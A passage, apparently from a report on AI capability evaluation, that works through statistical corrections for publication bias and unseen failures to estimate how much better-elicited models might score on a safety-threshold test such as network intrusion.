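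There are usually too few elicitation studies for these methods. Suppose six published gains have standard errors of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 and 6 points. Their weighted average has a standard error of 1.6 points, but the regression's corrected estimate has one of 7.4, because the regression extrapolates from studies of similar size to a hypothetical study with a standard error of zero. With an error that large, it would be hard to distinguish a gain of 10 points from no gain.

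The studies also vary in their models, tasks and baselines, so any pattern in the plot could have several causes. Many of the results also depend on each other. If the errors in n results have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the results carry as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones. Twelve gains measured against one copied baseline, with a correlation of 0.5, therefore carry about as much information as two independent gains. None of these corrections can remove an error that all the published studies share, such as a weak baseline, or add successes that people kept secret.

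### From published gains to a headroom estimate

An evaluator who can't trust an automatic correction can state the assumptions and check how much each one changes the estimate. Suppose eight teams have published gains of 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 16 and 22 points for similar models over the same bare prompt. Each gain has a standard error of 4 points, and the average gain is 12 points.

The evaluator starts by shrinking the largest gain to allow for luck. The eight gains have a variance of 22.75, and noise accounts for 16 of that. About 30% of the variance therefore comes from real differences between the methods, so the estimated true gain of the best method is 12 + 0.30 × (22 − 12), or 15 points. By comparison, *Reproducibility* reports that replications of psychology studies found effects half as large as the originals on average.

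The next assumption is the number of unseen failures. The table assumes that those methods were useless and that their measured gains varied around zero only by chance. (A few would by luck have beaten the smallest published gain, which this simple version ignores.)

| Unseen failures | Average gain per attempt | Real share of the variance | Estimated true gain of the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
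| 0 | 12.0 | 30% | 15.0 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 71% | 17.4 |
| 24 | 3.0 | 64% | 15.2 |
| 72 | 1.2 | 46% | 10.8 |
| 192 | 0.5 | 27% | 6.2 |

Only eight failures are enough to halve the average, but the estimate for the best method rises, because a few failures are evidence that methods really differ, which makes a high score more believable. With many more failures, the calculation attributes most of the best method's lead to luck.

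The correction in the last row is too large. A useless method would show a gain of at least 22 points, or 5.5 standard errors above zero, about once in 50 million tries, so luck isn't a plausible explanation even after 192 failures. The error comes from fitting one bell curve to a large group of useless methods and a small group of good ones. If the evaluator treats them as two groups and shrinks the best gain only towards the other successes, the estimate stays at 15 points however many failures there were.

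Evidence about the number of failures is imprecise. Starace's complete results contain roughly one failure for each gain of at least 5 points. Hu and Tang's main experiments had between 1.6 and 24 failures for each later prompt rewrite that helped. *Dead Science Walking* cites a study of social science experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. That gap is consistent with publication rates of 60% and 20%, a ratio of three, or 45% and 5%, a ratio of nine. As a middle case, the evaluator might assume three failures for each success, for a total of 24.

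Unseen successes raise the estimate of the best gain. With 24 failures, the bell curve for true gains has a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 5.4. If outsiders later try 300 new, independent methods, the expected best gain is 3 + 2.88 × 5.4, or about 18.6 points. If a private team is withholding a method that truly adds 25 points, the best gain is at least 25, whatever the public record contains.

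Finally, the evaluator must subtract the gain their own scaffold already captures. If that scaffold adds 6 points to the bare prompt's score, a best gain of 15 points leaves 9 points of headroom. The next table uses that case as its baseline, with a single fitted bell curve, and varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best gain (points) | Headroom (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 15 | 9 |
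| Standard error of 3 instead of 4 | 18 | 12 |
| Standard error of 5 instead of 4 | 13 | 7 |
| 8 unseen failures instead of 24 | 17 | 11 |
| 72 unseen failures instead of 24 | 11 | 5 |
| 300 new methods | 18 | 12 |
| One withheld method worth 25 points | 25 | 19 |
| Evaluator has captured 2 points instead of 6 | 15 | 13 |

Even if every assumption in the middle case were right, noise in the 22-point result would leave an error of about 6 points either way.

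In the earlier network intrusion example, the model scored 8 points below the level at which the developer had promised extra safeguards. If these gains carried over to that test, the developer would have to add the safeguards in the middle case, but not in the case with 72 failures or the one with a noisier measurement. The developer could settle part of the disagreement with little effort by rerunning the 22-point method on several hundred new questions. Finding out whether a 25-point method exists would require a new search, or disclosure by whoever has it.
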